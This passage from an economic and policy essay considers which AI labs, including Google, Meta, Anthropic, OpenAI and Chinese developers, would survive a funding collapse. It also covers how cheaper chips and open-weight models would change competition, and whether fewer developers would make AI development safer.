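Google could keep going even if nobody would lend to it. Its parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025 before capital spending, more than three times what OpenAI committed to spend on computing power in 2026. Alphabet has recently been spending more than it generates, so it would have to slow its construction of data centres, but not stop. If funding dried up generally, there might also be a recession that hurt advertising. Google's revenue still grew about 9% in the recession year of 2009, although it was a younger company then and was taking business from newspapers and television.

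Meta is less certain to remain at the frontier. Its shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. It then cut 21,000 jobs in two rounds, and its capital spending fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. But it kept training AI models throughout.

The hyperscalers would also cut back together. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected their capital spending at $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They couldn't sustain that growth without lenders, and the hyperscalers that had built data centres for OpenAI would also have losses to absorb.

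Governments could pay for a frontier lab, but the public labs that Schneier and Sanders point to are far smaller. Switzerland trained its public model, Apertus, on a supercomputer with fewer than 11,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 160 times as many chips.

| Case | Likely survivors | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
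| Investors refuse OpenAI alone | Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, perhaps with OpenAI under a new owner | Who buys OpenAI, and whether investors also turn against Anthropic |
| Private markets close | All five, if OpenAI can list | A failed listing, or a long fall in AI shares |
| Every market closes | Google, probably Meta, Anthropic for several years, and Chinese developers with company or state money | How long the closure lasts, how far advertising falls, and whether Anthropic keeps its customers |

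### Could cheap chips create new competitors?

A wave of failures would leave chips and data centres that others could buy or rent cheaply. The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002 is the obvious comparison. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and by one widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of the fibre in US long-distance networks carried traffic in 2001. Wholesale prices on some of the busiest routes fell by about 90% within a few years.

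Many of the builders failed. Global Crossing listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, listing $107 billion of assets, and its books turned out to be fraudulent.

Cheap fibre helped new services that used the networks, such as YouTube and Netflix streaming, but ownership of the networks became more concentrated. The phone company SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon, another phone company, bought WorldCom's successor, MCI, in 2006. Level 3 bought its competitor Global Crossing in 2011, and CenturyLink bought Level 3 in 2017.

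Something similar could happen in AI. Cheap chips would help companies that run existing models or train small ones, while the few buyers with cash would get the largest data centres.

The effect on costs could still be large. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At that price, renting a million H100s would cost about $29 billion a year. A 40% fall in price would cut the bill to $17 billion, and a 90% fall, as happened with fibre, would cut it to less than $3 billion. Prices could fall that far because electricity costs only about 10 cents an hour per chip, so an owner with no better offer would still gain by renting it out. But even at the lowest price, a new lab would need billions of dollars for chips alone, when investors had stopped funding labs.

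Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips have already fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The article attributes the fall partly to new export controls that left extra chips in the United States. Costlier financing and delays in building data centres also reduced demand. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports.

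These price cuts don't yet help anyone train a frontier model. SpaceX reduced its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. He has chips to rent out, so he gains if customers believe him. But the claim is plausible, because a developer can't easily combine thousands of small clusters in different buildings into one large one.

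Chips also age much faster than fibre. A cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas more efficient chips are available within a few years. Owners would therefore have to find users for surplus chips quickly, although the buildings and their electricity connections would stay useful for longer.

Old chips have held their value better than many critics expected. H100s went on sale in 2022, yet their rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). In September the main reason seemed to be a shortage of newer chips. That shortage would end if labs closed and released newer chips onto the market, so the increase is weak evidence of what H100s would be worth after a crash.

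### Could open-weight models take the labs' place?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. These models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was about the size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

This limits how much the surviving labs could charge. Even if only Google and Anthropic remained, customers could switch to a free model that matched what those companies had sold four months earlier. The survivors would have more pricing power over customers who need the best model, for example to find software flaws before criminals do.

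Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers don't depend on American investors. Alibaba can fund its models from e-commerce profits, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A funding crisis in the United States could frighten Chinese investors too, but the Chinese state would probably support some of these companies.

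It's harder to tell whether Chinese companies could lead. They owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than Anthropic alone used. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smuggling probably doesn't close much of the gap.

Following is also easier than leading. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers, and followers can learn from published research which ideas work. If the American labs slowed down, Chinese developers might catch up within months and then progress more slowly. The four-month gap only measures how fast they follow, so it can't settle whether they would slow down after catching up.

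They might also stop publishing their models' weights. A developer that is behind gains users by publishing weights, but once it is ahead it can charge for access. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

Having fewer developers might reduce the pressure to rush. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

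Anthropic's share filing gives some support to this view. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. This reason to move fast would weaken if some of the rivals disappeared.

One strong rival may be enough to keep a race going. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one three years later, after Google released Gemini 3. Going from five developers to three might therefore do little to slow the race if the three were closely matched.

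An agreement on limits would be easier to keep with fewer members. If each developer had a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance that all five did, and a 73% chance if there were only three. The remaining companies would probably need the government's permission to make such an agreement, because US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. With fewer competitors, they would also find it easier to agree secretly on prices.

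If private funding dried up, slower growth in computing power might do more for safety than a reduction in the number of labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If growth fell to 50% a year, the next fourfold increase would take almost three and a half years. Researchers would have more time to study each generation of models, although models would still improve through better training methods.

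**Concentration of power.** If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, Google would account for half of the computing power used by the three remaining developers, based on the 2025 figures. Four people would control all three companies: Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of those at Alphabet, and Musk controls SpaceX. No outside investor could overrule them on how their companies used a powerful model. Governments still could, and might find three companies easier to supervise than five, but such rich companies could lobby hard against new rules.

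**The loss of independent labs.** The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started their labs partly because they didn't trust large companies such as Google with AI. Schneier and Sanders argue that market pressure has since made both labs behave like ordinary corporations. If they are right, the public would lose less if a larger company absorbed the labs.

There is some evidence that an independent lab can influence its competitors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. Governments were also pressing for such policies at the time, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

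DeepMind's history shows what can happen after a takeover. Its founders were worried about AI safety and obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They later spent years seeking more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind has kept publishing safety research, so a takeover doesn't have to end that work, but it gives the parent company the final decision on when to release a model.

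If American developers slowed down, China could take the lead, and any limits the American developers had agreed on would cover less of the frontier. The more they slowed, the more likely this would be. If OpenAI closed while Google and Anthropic continued at full speed, the American lead might hardly change. If every American developer stopped training for a year, Chinese developers would have time to catch up unless their shortage of chips held them back, because the pause would be three times as long as the current gap between closed and open-weight models.
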